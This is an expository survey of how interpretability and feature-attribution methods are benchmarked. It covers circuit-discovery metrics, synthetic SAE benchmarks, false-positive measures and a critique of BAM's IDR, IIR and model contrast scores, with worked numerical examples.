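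$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the answer to the other input. If $f = 1$, the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the whole model does. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps, and report two summaries:

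$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

A circuit scores well on CPR (higher is better) if it performs the task well, and on CMD (lower is better) if it behaves like the model. The two metrics can conflict because $f$ can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely.

MIB includes one network with a known circuit, trained on IOI following InterpBench's approach. For this network, Mueller and colleagues could calculate AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks the circuit's connections above the others. The table compares the AUROC scores with CMD scores for the same task in two ordinary models.

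| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaged over internal activity | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact swap of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Swapping each connection exactly gave the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Information flow routes, which keeps a connection when one component's output resembles the next one's input, matched a version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact swapping was limited because it is slow, so it used fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. With only one known circuit, it is hard to say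 whether these reversals come from the methods, the networks or the two ways of scoring.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Combining several methods gave the best CPR scores, and choosing connections more carefully gave especially good CMD scores, so no entry was the clear winner. None of the new circuit methods has a reported score on the network with the known circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits favoured the correct answer more strongly than the full model did.

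Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores of this kind can distinguish a better circuit from a worse one. They took known circuits, including ten from InterpBench, and replaced some of the connections with others, keeping each circuit the same size. For each version, they replaced the activity outside the circuit and scored how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. Then they measured how often each version gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs.

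With replacement activity from other inputs, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench task. With zeros as the replacement, it did so in 8.4 to 70.2% of pairs. On one task, the score with zeros wrongly ranked other circuits above the known circuit in 72% of comparisons, and those circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The constants left outside InterpBench's circuits may partly explain these results.

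These results are a strong argument against replacing activity with zeros. They are weaker evidence against using activity from other inputs. In that case, the two measures differ mainly in whether they compare probabilities or final answers, and many of the misranked circuits were nearly equal. Geng and colleagues also define the better circuit by its answers rather than by its overlap with the known one. The problem also occurs without artificial alterations. Among circuits that four existing methods found in pretrained models, the score ranked the worse one higher in 13 to 24% of pairs.

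### Variables and features

MIB's other track concerns where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. To test a proposed location, the researcher runs the model on $17 + 25$ but replaces the activity at that location with the activity from a run on $30 + 47$, which has no carry. If the location holds the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the model's activity by training on this kind of swap, did best. SAE features did no better than individual neurons. In isolating the continent of a city in Gemma-2, for example, DAS succeeded in 75% of tests, neurons in 66% and SAE features in 64%. In the competition, non-linear versions of DAS raised the score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find variables that aren't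 in the model, and this test would count those false positives as successes.

Every method did badly on the carry. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not use a carry at all. The "correct answer" is a guess about how the model works, so a poor score could mean that either the method or the guess is wrong. A poor score for SAE features is ambiguous in the same way, because nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses.

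### Planting 16,384 features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid the problem by leaving out the language model. They generate artificial activity from features they have chosen, then train SAEs to recover them. Each feature $i$ is a direction $d_i$ in a space with 768 dimensions, and each example is a sum

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $c_i$ is zero unless the feature is active and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap, as researchers believe they do in real models. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form hierarchies in which "golden retriever", say, can be active only if "dog" is.

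The standard test trains an SAE with 4,096 units and matches each unit to the planted feature with the closest direction. Precision is the share of the unit's activations that occur when the feature is present, so false positives lower it. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the unit detects, and F1 combines the two. Planted features that no unit matches don't lower any of these scores, and with 4,096 units there must be at least 12,288 such features.

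The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. Allowing more SAE units to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

SAEs learn by reconstructing the original activity from their active units, and developers often judge them by how accurately they do it. SynthSAEBench shows that this measure can be misleading. An SAE design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activity best but had poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its F1 fell. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between the features' directions instead of learning the features.

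The benchmark is intended as a minimum standard. SAEs assume that features are directions, and that assumption is true in the benchmark, so an SAE design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. Several of the results also match findings from real language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct poorly. However, the number of features and how much they overlap are guesses.

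Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite another synthetic experiment in which a common SAE design recovered 98.4% of the planted features with 20 active units but 23.4% with 50. They treat this as evidence that results are sensitive to the settings, not as a ranking of methods for language models.

### A trained model with readable neurons

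*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each word and sets the rest to zero. Each active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the MLP's output, so the output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. This is the kind of decomposition an SAE is meant to find.

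The researchers used the model to compare SAEs, which reconstruct an MLP's output from itself, with transcoders, which predict that output from the MLP's input. For each neuron's vector, they found the closest vector each method had learned. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The SAE had enough units to represent the true answer exactly, but didn't learn it. The transcoder also scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active units or the SAE design.

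This ground truth is weaker than a planted one because nobody chose what the neurons would stand for. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 of them by having GPT-4o-mini describe when each neuron is active, then use the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing. Such scores should also be compared with those of random networks, which can be surprisingly high. Even when neurons score well, one concept may be spread across several of them, and an SAE that gathered it into a single feature would then score lower.

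The comparison may favour transcoders too, since a transcoder has nearly the same form as the MLP whose neurons serve as the answer. The score matches each true neuron to its nearest learned feature, so a learned feature that matches no neuron doesn't lower the score. The benchmark can therefore show that a method missed a neuron, but it doesn't count false positives.

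## Counting false positives

To count false positives, a researcher has to know which features don't matter and which features the attribution method treats as important. Most methods only give each feature a score, so the researcher has to decide how high a score counts as important or choose a measure that doesn't need a cutoff.

### One map, several error rates

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 20 of them relevant, and a method gives these scores:

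| Score | Relevant pixels | Irrelevant pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0 | 4 | 56 |

The simplest measure, used by Zhou and colleagues, is the share of the total attribution, or attribution mass, that falls on relevant pixels. The scores here add up to 100, and relevant pixels account for 60, so the share is 60%. A uniform map, which gives every pixel the same score, would get 20%, because relevant pixels make up 20% of the image.

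Other measures need a cut-off. If the method marks the 20 highest-scoring pixels as important, it marks 12 relevant pixels and 8 irrelevant ones. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are relevant, which is $12/20 = 0.6$. Recall is the share of relevant pixels that the method marks, which is also $12/20$ because this example happens to have 20 relevant pixels. The false positive rate is the share of irrelevant pixels that the method marks, which is $8/80 = 0.1$. The same eight errors therefore make up 40% of the marked pixels but only 10% of the irrelevant ones.

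Moving the cut-off changes all three numbers.

| Pixels marked | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone could make this method look accurate by marking ten pixels and reporting the precision, or make it look bad by marking forty.

AUROC avoids the choice of a cut-off by covering all of them. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, with ties counting as half. For this map it is 0.81. But AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while people mostly look at the top. If 10 of 1,000 pixels are relevant and the method ranks them 11th to 20th, the AUROC is 0.99 even though the ten brightest pixels are all false positives.

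### The size of the region

The same error rates can also mean different things in different images. If relevant pixels make up a share $\pi$ of the image, and a method has recall $r$ and false positive rate $q$, its precision is

$$\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + q\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $q = 0.1$, as in the example, a region that covers 20% of the image gives a precision of 0.6. In real benchmarks, the share of the input that is relevant varies widely. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) sets seven tasks on 50,000 molecules from a public database. In one task the network has to detect boron, and the relevant atoms make up about 4% of a molecule that contains it. In another it has to detect more than four rings, and the relevant atoms make up 64%. A method with the same recall and false positive rate as in the example would have a precision of 0.20 on the boron molecule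 and 0.91 on the one with many rings.

Attribution mass has the same problem, since 60% is impressive for a region that covers 4% of the input and worse than a uniform map for one that covers 64%. In their watermark study, Clark and colleagues correct for this by dividing the average score inside the region by the average over the whole image, so a uniform map gets 1. The map in the example gets 3. But the highest possible value is $1/\pi$, which is 5 in the example and less than 1.6 for a region covering 64%, so these ratios aren't comparable across regions of different sizes either. Rescaling the mass share $m$ to

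$$\frac{m - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

fixes both ends, with 0 for a uniform map and 1 for a perfect one. The example gets 0.5.

### When the measures pick different winners

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on synthetic tables with 20 features each. Five or six of the features determine the label, depending on the task, and the rest are noise. One of the five methods, AGOP-IxG, is Katakam's own. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix that keeps the directions in which the model's output usually varies across the training data and removes the others. It then multiplies the result by each feature's distance from its average.

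The table shows three of the methods on two measures. Precision is the overlap between a method's top features and the true ones. Noise mass is the share of attribution that goes to noise features, so lower is better. The last row gives the values expected from scores that ignore the data.

| Method | Linear: precision | Linear: noise mass | Sparse: precision | Sparse: noise mass | Interaction: precision | Interaction: noise mass |
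|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.066 | 0.514 | 0.244 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.423 | 0.619 | 0.367 | 0.629 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.160 | 0.515 | 0.409 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Chance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

On the linear task, LIME picks the right features slightly more often than AGOP-IxG but assigns more than twice as much attribution to the noise features. Precision depends only on which features rank highest, so LIME can rank the five true features first and still assign small scores to the other fifteen, which add up to 17%. A reader who looks only at the top features would prefer LIME, or at least have no reason to avoid it here, but AGOP-IxG might be better when another program uses all the scores. On the interaction task, where the label depends on products of features, LIME is close to chance on both measures.

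The noise mass may not consist entirely of false positives. Katakam calculates the correct scores from the formula behind the labels, not from the trained network. On the harder tasks, the network reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels included random errors, so it had memorised those errors, possibly by using the noise features. Katakam allows for this by scoring only the examples that the network gets right, but a network can use a noise feature on those too.

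### When the object should score lower than the scene

The pasted objects don't help BAM's scene network identify the scene, so an attribution method should give a pasted dog a low score. Yang and Kim (2019), in *BIM*, an early version of the BAM paper, test this by comparing two scores from the same method. The dog's score alone is a poor test, because 0.3 may be high for one method and low for another, and a method that scored everything zero would look perfect.

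Let $e_i(f,x)$ be the score of pixel $i$ for network $f$ and image $x$, and let $R$ be the set of pixels that the object covers. The region's average attribution is

$$g(f,x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} e_i(f,x).$$

Yang and Kim calculate this for an image with the object, $x_{\text{obj}}$, and for the same scene without it, $x_{\text{scene}}$. The pixels in $R$ show a dog in the first image and a piece of bedroom in the second. Since the scene network classifies bedrooms, the piece of bedroom should score higher. The input dependence rate (IDR) is the share of the $N$ image pairs in which it does:

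$$\mathrm{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(f, x^{(n)}_{\text{obj}}) < g(f, x^{(n)}_{\text{scene}})\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They use only images that the network classifies correctly, and they count only positive scores.

Random regions gave an IDR of about 50%. Of the methods tested, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, even though the plain gradient takes the least compute and several of the others are refinements of it. The test used 100 images, so an IDR near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

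Yang and Kim describe $1 - \mathrm{IDR}$ as the false positive rate, but IDR does not measure the size of the scores. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. If the dog gets 0.70 and the bedroom behind it gets 0.72, the pair counts as a success, although anyone looking at the map would see a highlighted dog. If the dog gets 0.02 and the bedroom gets 0.01, the pair counts as a false positive, although neither would be visible. A uniform map gets an IDR of zero because the two averages are always equal, so it scores worse than random numbers.

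The covered piece of scene may also be something the network doesn't use, such as a blank wall behind the dog. The scene network did become more confident about most images without the object, but the final paper's text and table disagree on how many. The text gives 86.7%, while the table lists that figure under the object network and 79.5% under the scene network, which IDR uses. If the table is right, the covered scene may not matter in about a fifth of the images, and even a perfect method might not reach an IDR of 100%.

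IDR is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often any one of them misleads people. A method that scores well above 50% responds to the difference between an object that was no use to the network and a scene that it needed.

### A dog that leaves the output unchanged

The input independence rate (IIR) doesn't need the BAM dataset. It works on any network whose gradients are available, because Yang and Kim create the unimportant feature themselves. They start with a picture of a dog, add it to an image $x$ as a patch $\delta$, and adjust the patch by gradient descent to minimise

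$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 \;-\; \eta_1\|\delta\|^2 \;+\; \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $f$ gives the network's raw class scores, so the first term keeps those scores close to their values without the patch. That term alone would be smallest if the patch disappeared, so the second term, with weight $\eta_1 = 0.01$, rewards a large patch. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalizes pixel values outside the valid range and changes outside the dog's outline. The result still looks like a dog because the search begins with one. In one example, the dog is clearly visible, yet the first term is only 0.2.

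If the output hasn't changed, Yang and Kim argue, the explanation shouldn't change much either. IIR is the share of images in which the region's average attribution stays within a tolerance $t$:

$$\mathrm{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{|g(f,x^{(n)}+\delta^{(n)}) - g(f,x^{(n)})|}{g(f,x^{(n)})} < t\right].$$

They set $t$ to 10%. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient again did best. Most of the other methods changed the region's score by more than 10% in more than 80 of the 100 images. Guided backpropagation highlighted the dog especially clearly. The ranking was roughly the same when they measured the average size of the change instead of counting images. They conclude that methods which multiply by the input, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, tend to show what is in the picture whether or not it affects the output, and they question whether to multiply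 by the input at all.

The plain gradient has an advantage in this test, though. In a linear model where two pixels have weights of $1$ and $-1$ and both have the value 1, a patch that adds 4 to each pixel leaves the output unchanged. The gradient stays at $(1, -1)$ because the gradient of a linear model doesn't depend on the input. Gradient times input goes from $(1, -1)$ to $(5, -5)$. These scores are correct by the model standard, since one pixel now raises the output by 5 and the other lowers it by 5. But IIR counts negative scores as zero, so the region's average rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and the method fails. With the negative scores included, the average would have stayed at zero.

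The same thing can happen in real networks, even though they aren't linear. The optimised dog may contain some details that raise the class score and others that lower it by the same amount. A network that responds to both is still using the dog, so a method that highlights the dog may be right.

Yang and Kim also call $1 - \mathrm{IIR}$ a false positive rate, but this claim is weaker than the one about IDR. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a method that lowers the region's score from 0.6 to 0.3 when the dog appears counts as highlighting the dog. The change is also measured relative to the score, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 fails and a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 passes. Yang and Kim chose the 10% threshold by judging when the difference became visible in the maps, and they say the right value depends on the application.

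A high IIR does not show that a method is good. A uniform map always passes, and a map of new random numbers for each image nearly always would, because the average of a thousand random numbers hardly varies. Both maps score at or below chance on IDR, which is a good reason to report the two measures together.

### Shapes hidden in noise

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of synthetic images by Clark, Wilming and Haufe, grades every pixel instead of one region's average. The label depends on tetrominoes, shapes made of four joined squares, which the researchers add to a background. There are four tasks:

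| Task | What determines the label |
|---|---|
| LIN | A T-shape near the top left or an L-shape near the bottom right |
| MULT | The same two shapes, which multiply the background instead of adding to it |
| RIGID | A T-shape or an L-shape, moved and rotated at random |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, and the label depends on whether they have the same sign (lighter or darker) |

The background consists of independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing creates suppressor variables. A background pixel next to the shape then shares some of its noise with the shape's pixels, so a network can use that pixel to remove noise from the shape. XAI-TRIS applies the data standard and counts attribution on such pixels as a false positive.

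Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods using precision, the share of mass inside the shape, and the earth mover's distance. The earth mover's distance measures how much of the map's mass must move, and how far, to reach the correct pixels. Near misses therefore add little to the distance. In an image of 64 × 64 pixels, moving 40% of the mass by one pixel adds less than 0.005 after dividing by the greatest possible distance, while moving it 40 pixels adds 0.18. The share of mass inside the shape would be the same in both cases.

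For comparison, they included four maps that don't depend on the network: random numbers, the input image itself, and the outputs of two edge filters that predate deep learning. The Sobel filter measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, and the Laplace filter measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours. An attribution method that can't beat these maps may still be correct, but its score isn't evidence that it reveals anything about the network.

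Many of the methods often did not clearly outperform random maps or edge filters. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on RIGID and XOR. Most of the methods beat the baselines on precision, however.

These results are compatible. Suppose 250 of 4,096 pixels are relevant, and a method gives each of them a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.1. Its precision is perfect, but 61% of the mass lies outside the shape. When the noise is smooth, a Laplace filter produces very little of this faint background, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and only the shape has sharp edges. So much of the filter's success probably comes from the images. Someone looking only at the brightest pixels would often be better off with one of the attribution methods.

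*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* later introduced PatternLocal, a method meant to remove false positives, and tested it on the same tasks. PatternLocal makes a linear approximation of the network around one input, then scores each feature by how closely the feature varies with the approximation's output across similar training examples.

Its designers illustrate this with three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The third feature is a suppressor, and the ideal model calculates $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. The gradient of this product is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$. If $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the gradient is $(-1, 2, 3)$, so $x_3$ has the highest score even though it carries no information about the label. PatternLocal gives $x_3$ a score of zero, because the contributions of $d$ to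 the approximation cancel and its output doesn't vary with $x_3$.

In the image tests, the researchers tuned every method's settings on a separate set of images so that its maps matched the known answers as closely as possible. The comparison is fair but generous, because users in practice have no known answers to tune on. PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods on XOR and RIGID, but on RIGID with smoothed backgrounds it only matched the edge filters or did worse.

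The filters lost their advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions. These lesions have soft outlines and the surrounding anatomy is detailed. In the examples shown, the filters therefore missed the lesions, while PatternLocal placed its highest scores close to them. This makes an edge filter a harder baseline to beat on images with crisp shapes than on others.

### Edges, brightness and other empty explanations

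Trivial maps can also be used to test the measures. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made a map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, and ran it through several tests that don't require ground truth. One of them, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Multiplying by 0.5 only dims the image, which networks can usually still recognise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the nearly constant map scored about as well as real attribution methods. A composite score intended to catch such cases also failed to detect it. The map did score low on ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the deleted pixels by blending the surrounding ones.

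To find out which tests to trust, Domeniconi and colleagues pasted geometric shapes onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They used the same range of backgrounds for every shape, so the background couldn't have helped the networks, which were about 99% accurate. Of all the tests compared, Average Drop agreed least with the known answers.

Trivial maps can also score well above zero on measures that use ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues grade each map by its cosine similarity to the correct one. A uniform map scores $\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the image the shape covers, so it gets 0.45 if the shape covers 20%. The 0.65 scored by the map in the 100-pixel example is therefore much less impressive than it would be if a uniform map scored zero.

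The raw image is a more informative baseline than a constant. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues found that the presence of a watermark explained 51% of the variation in the watermarked area's relative brightness, and 39% of the variation in that area's relative score from a Laplace filter, which detects edges. The figures for the attribution methods were similar. The methods could therefore have been responding to the watermark's sharp edges or to its brightness, since a translucent watermark lightens the pixels beneath it.

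They separated these explanations by reversing the pixel encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures and their edges stayed the same, but the watermarked pixels now had lower numbers instead of higher ones. Networks trained on the reversed images classified them about as well as before. Two methods, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and one form of LRP, still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests that they respond mainly to edges. Gradient SHAP and the other form of LRP now gave it less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three types of network and showed no clear shift for the third.

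This is hard to defend under either standard. Some of these networks had learned to use the watermark as a clue, and whether a method credited it depended on an arbitrary choice of number format. This probably happens because these methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline of zero, so they give no credit to whichever colour the format stores as zero. The effect would raise their scores on a benchmark that used only bright planted objects and lower them on one that used only dark objects.

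In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues altered whole photographs instead of a small area. They separated each photograph into hue, lightness and saturation, then darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more credit in bright images than in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness.

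### Inputs where nothing should stand out

Several of these measures fail when an input has no relevant features. In a molecule without boron, no atom is more relevant than the others to the answer "no boron". Any map then has 0% of its mass on relevant atoms, and AUROC is undefined because there are no relevant atoms to compare with the rest. Marking the top five atoms as relevant produces five false positives, no matter how evenly the method spreads its scores.

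Such inputs can make up most of a dataset. In B-XAIC they are 98% of the molecules in the boron task and 63% in the task of detecting indole, a structure of two fused rings, but only 1% in the ring-counting task. With a tenth of the 50,000 molecules set aside for testing, an average AUROC for boron would cover about 110 molecules and leave out nearly 4,900.

Proszewska and colleagues therefore grade these molecules separately, with a standard rule for outliers that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of a molecule's scores. The method passes if every score lies between

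$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad\text{and}\quad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

WOMBAT uses the same kind of test on molecules without its motifs. The test catches a method that singles out one atom for no reason, which is probably the most misleading error in practice, but it often passes random noise. If a method gave each atom a random number between 0 and 1, the limits would be about $-0.5$ and $1.5$, so the method would almost always pass. Random numbers from a normal distribution would fail on more than a fifth of average-sized molecules (about 35 atoms).

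The rule can also be too strict. If a method gives zero to more than three-quarters of the atoms, both quartiles are zero, and any nonzero score, however small, counts as an outlier. A nearly empty map could therefore fail while a noisy one passes.

An outlier can still describe the network correctly. A molecule without indole may contain a pair of rings that closely resembles it, and a network could respond to that pair but still output "no". A map that highlighted those rings would then show what the network responded to. This is unlikely to matter for boron, which the best networks detected almost perfectly. It matters more for finding rings with more than six atoms. The best network's average F1 across the two classes was only 0.70 on that task, so it had clearly learned something other than the rule that defines the answer.

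## The model contrast score and its limits

BAM's other measure, the model contrast score (MCS), compares two networks on the same images, whereas IDR and IIR compare two images in the same network. Yang and Kim run an attribution method on the object network and the scene network, and measure how much more importance it gives the pasted object in the object network, which relies on that object. As with IDR, they compare scores because methods use different scales, and because rewarding low scores alone would make a map of zeros look free of false positives. A map of zeros gives the object the same score in both networks, so it gains nothing from the comparison.

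### From pixels to a single score

The calculation averages twice and then subtracts. The first average, $g(f,x)$, is the same as in IDR: the mean attribution of the pixels that the object covers. The second is over the $N$ correctly classified images:

$$G(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(f,x^{(n)}).$$

The score is the difference between a network $f_1$ that needs the object and a network $f_2$ that needs it less:

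$$\mathrm{MCS} = G(f_1) - G(f_2).$$

Suppose a dog's average attribution on two images is 0.7 and 0.5 in the object network, and 0.2 and 0.4 in the scene network. Then $G$ is 0.6 for the object network and 0.3 for the scene network, so the MCS is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

Yang and Kim use the formula to compute two scores. The absolute score compares the object network with the scene network. The relative score compares each network trained with dogs in only some scene classes against the network trained with dogs in all ten.

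On 10,000 images, TCAV and Grad-CAM had high absolute scores. Most of the other methods' maps changed in the right direction, but by varying amounts. The scores were robust to changes in the size and position of the objects. The researchers also repeated the calculation with random regions in place of the object's outline, to estimate how much contrast a method shows when its maps are simply brighter overall for one network.

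The relative score is based on the correlation between each method's contrast across the dog networks and the accuracy each network lost when the dog was removed. TCAV had the highest correlation, with Grad-CAM close behind. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed from one network to the next, and the dog's edges stayed visible in all of them.

These correlations are less informative than they look, because the accuracy losses fall into two groups, large for the first six networks and close to zero for the last four. A method that gave the dog one score in the first six networks and a lower one in the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with the losses, while a method whose score fell by the same amount from each network to the next would get only 0.87. The test therefore shows whether a method separates the two groups, but provides little evidence of whether it can track gradual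 changes in importance. Correlation also ignores the size of the score differences, so a method could do well even if they were too small for anyone to see.

Anyone repeating the test should also check which scene they are using. The released software's PyPI page lists 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms for the relative score, but the published accuracy losses are for bamboo forests.

### A better score for the worse method

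Suppose two methods, A and B, give these average scores on maps that run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Object network: object | Object network: scene | Scene network: object | Scene network: scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Method A has an MCS of $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$, and method B has $0.06 - 0.01 = 0.05$. BAM is meant to catch false positives, but its main score ranks A well above B even though A produces one. In the scene network, A gives the object twice the score of the scene, so someone looking at that map would see a bright dog and conclude that the network uses dogs to recognise bedrooms. B correctly scores the object below the scene, at a quarter of the scene's score.

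MCS doesn't detect the mistake because it is calculated without the scene's scores. It does measure a real property of A, whose score for the object falls by a third when the object stops mattering. A developer with both networks could use that drop to work out which one relies more on dogs. But most people have only one network and one map, and A's map would mislead them.

### Why rescaling the maps doesn't help

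Yang and Kim describe rescaling the maps of some methods so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1, after capping each map at its 99th percentile. Rescaling every map this way would make no difference to B, because B's maps can already run from 0 to 1. MCS depends on the average score, which is low for a sparse map however bright its peaks are. If the object covers 1,000 pixels and B gives 60 of them a score of 1 and the rest 0, the average is 0.06.

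Even a perfect sparse method would score lower than A. Suppose the object network relies on just those 60 pixels, and the method marks them for that network but marks nothing on the object for the scene network. Its MCS would be 0.06, a fifth of A's.

The cap at the 99th percentile helps only if very few pixels have extreme values. *SmoothGrad* reports that a few pixels often have much larger gradients than the average, and that maps can come out almost entirely black unless the extremes are capped. But if 2% of the pixels have values far above the rest, the 99th percentile falls among them, and the other 98% stay close to zero.

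Rescaling also lets a change elsewhere in the map alter the object's score. Suppose the object's raw average is 2 in both networks. In the object network, the brightest pixel scores 4, so the object's rescaled average is 0.5. In the scene network, a window scores 10, so the object's rescaled average is 0.2. The MCS is 0.30, the same as A's, although the method gave the object the same attribution in both networks. One could defend this result, since the object became less prominent compared with the window. But the score doesn't show whether the method lowered its estimate for the object or raised it for something else.

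Using raw scores would avoid that problem, but raw attributions from two networks have no common unit. If a designer doubles all the weights and constants in the last layer of the object network, the class scores and their gradients double too, even though the network still picks the same class for every image. If A's scores in the example were raw gradients, the object's average would go from 0.90 to 1.80 and the MCS from 0.30 to 1.20.

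### The plain gradient's mixed results

Yang and Kim found that the plain gradient did well on IDR and IIR but had a low MCS. They take this as a sign that the three measures are complementary, which may be right, but the sparse-map problem could also explain it. IDR and IIR are relative comparisons within one network, so unlike MCS, they don't penalise a method for having low averages. Grad-CAM has an advantage on MCS because its maps are coarse and their bright areas tend to cover whole objects.

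We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right, since the gradient's maps may also have changed very little between the two networks. Recalculating the contrast in a way that doesn't depend on brightness would help distinguish the explanations, and the models and data are public.

If brightness matters, smoothing a map could raise its MCS without making it more accurate. Smoothing flattens isolated peaks, so the remaining pixels get higher scores after rescaling. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) tested attributions by deleting one patch of a photograph at a time and found that SmoothGrad made every method it was combined with less correct. But Grad-CAM was among the best of its family in the same test, so its success on BAM is probably not just a result of its smooth maps.

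### TCAV's score is a different quantity

TCAV had the best correlation in BAM, but its score is a share of images, not an average over pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that the score depends only on the sign of each image's response to the concept. If moving towards "dog" raises the class score slightly in every image, the TCAV score is 1. If it raises the class score by a large amount in 80% of the images and lowers it in the rest, the TCAV score is 0.8.

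TCAV should give a concept that doesn't matter a score of about 0.5, whereas a pixel that doesn't matter should score 0. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains that a TCAV score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, while a low score means it has a strong negative one. The ideal MCS for TCAV is therefore $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*. If TCAV wrongly gave the dog a score of 0 in the scene network, meaning that dogs count against the scene, the MCS would be 1. Under Yang and Kim's rule that a higher contrast is better, this error would get the best possible score.

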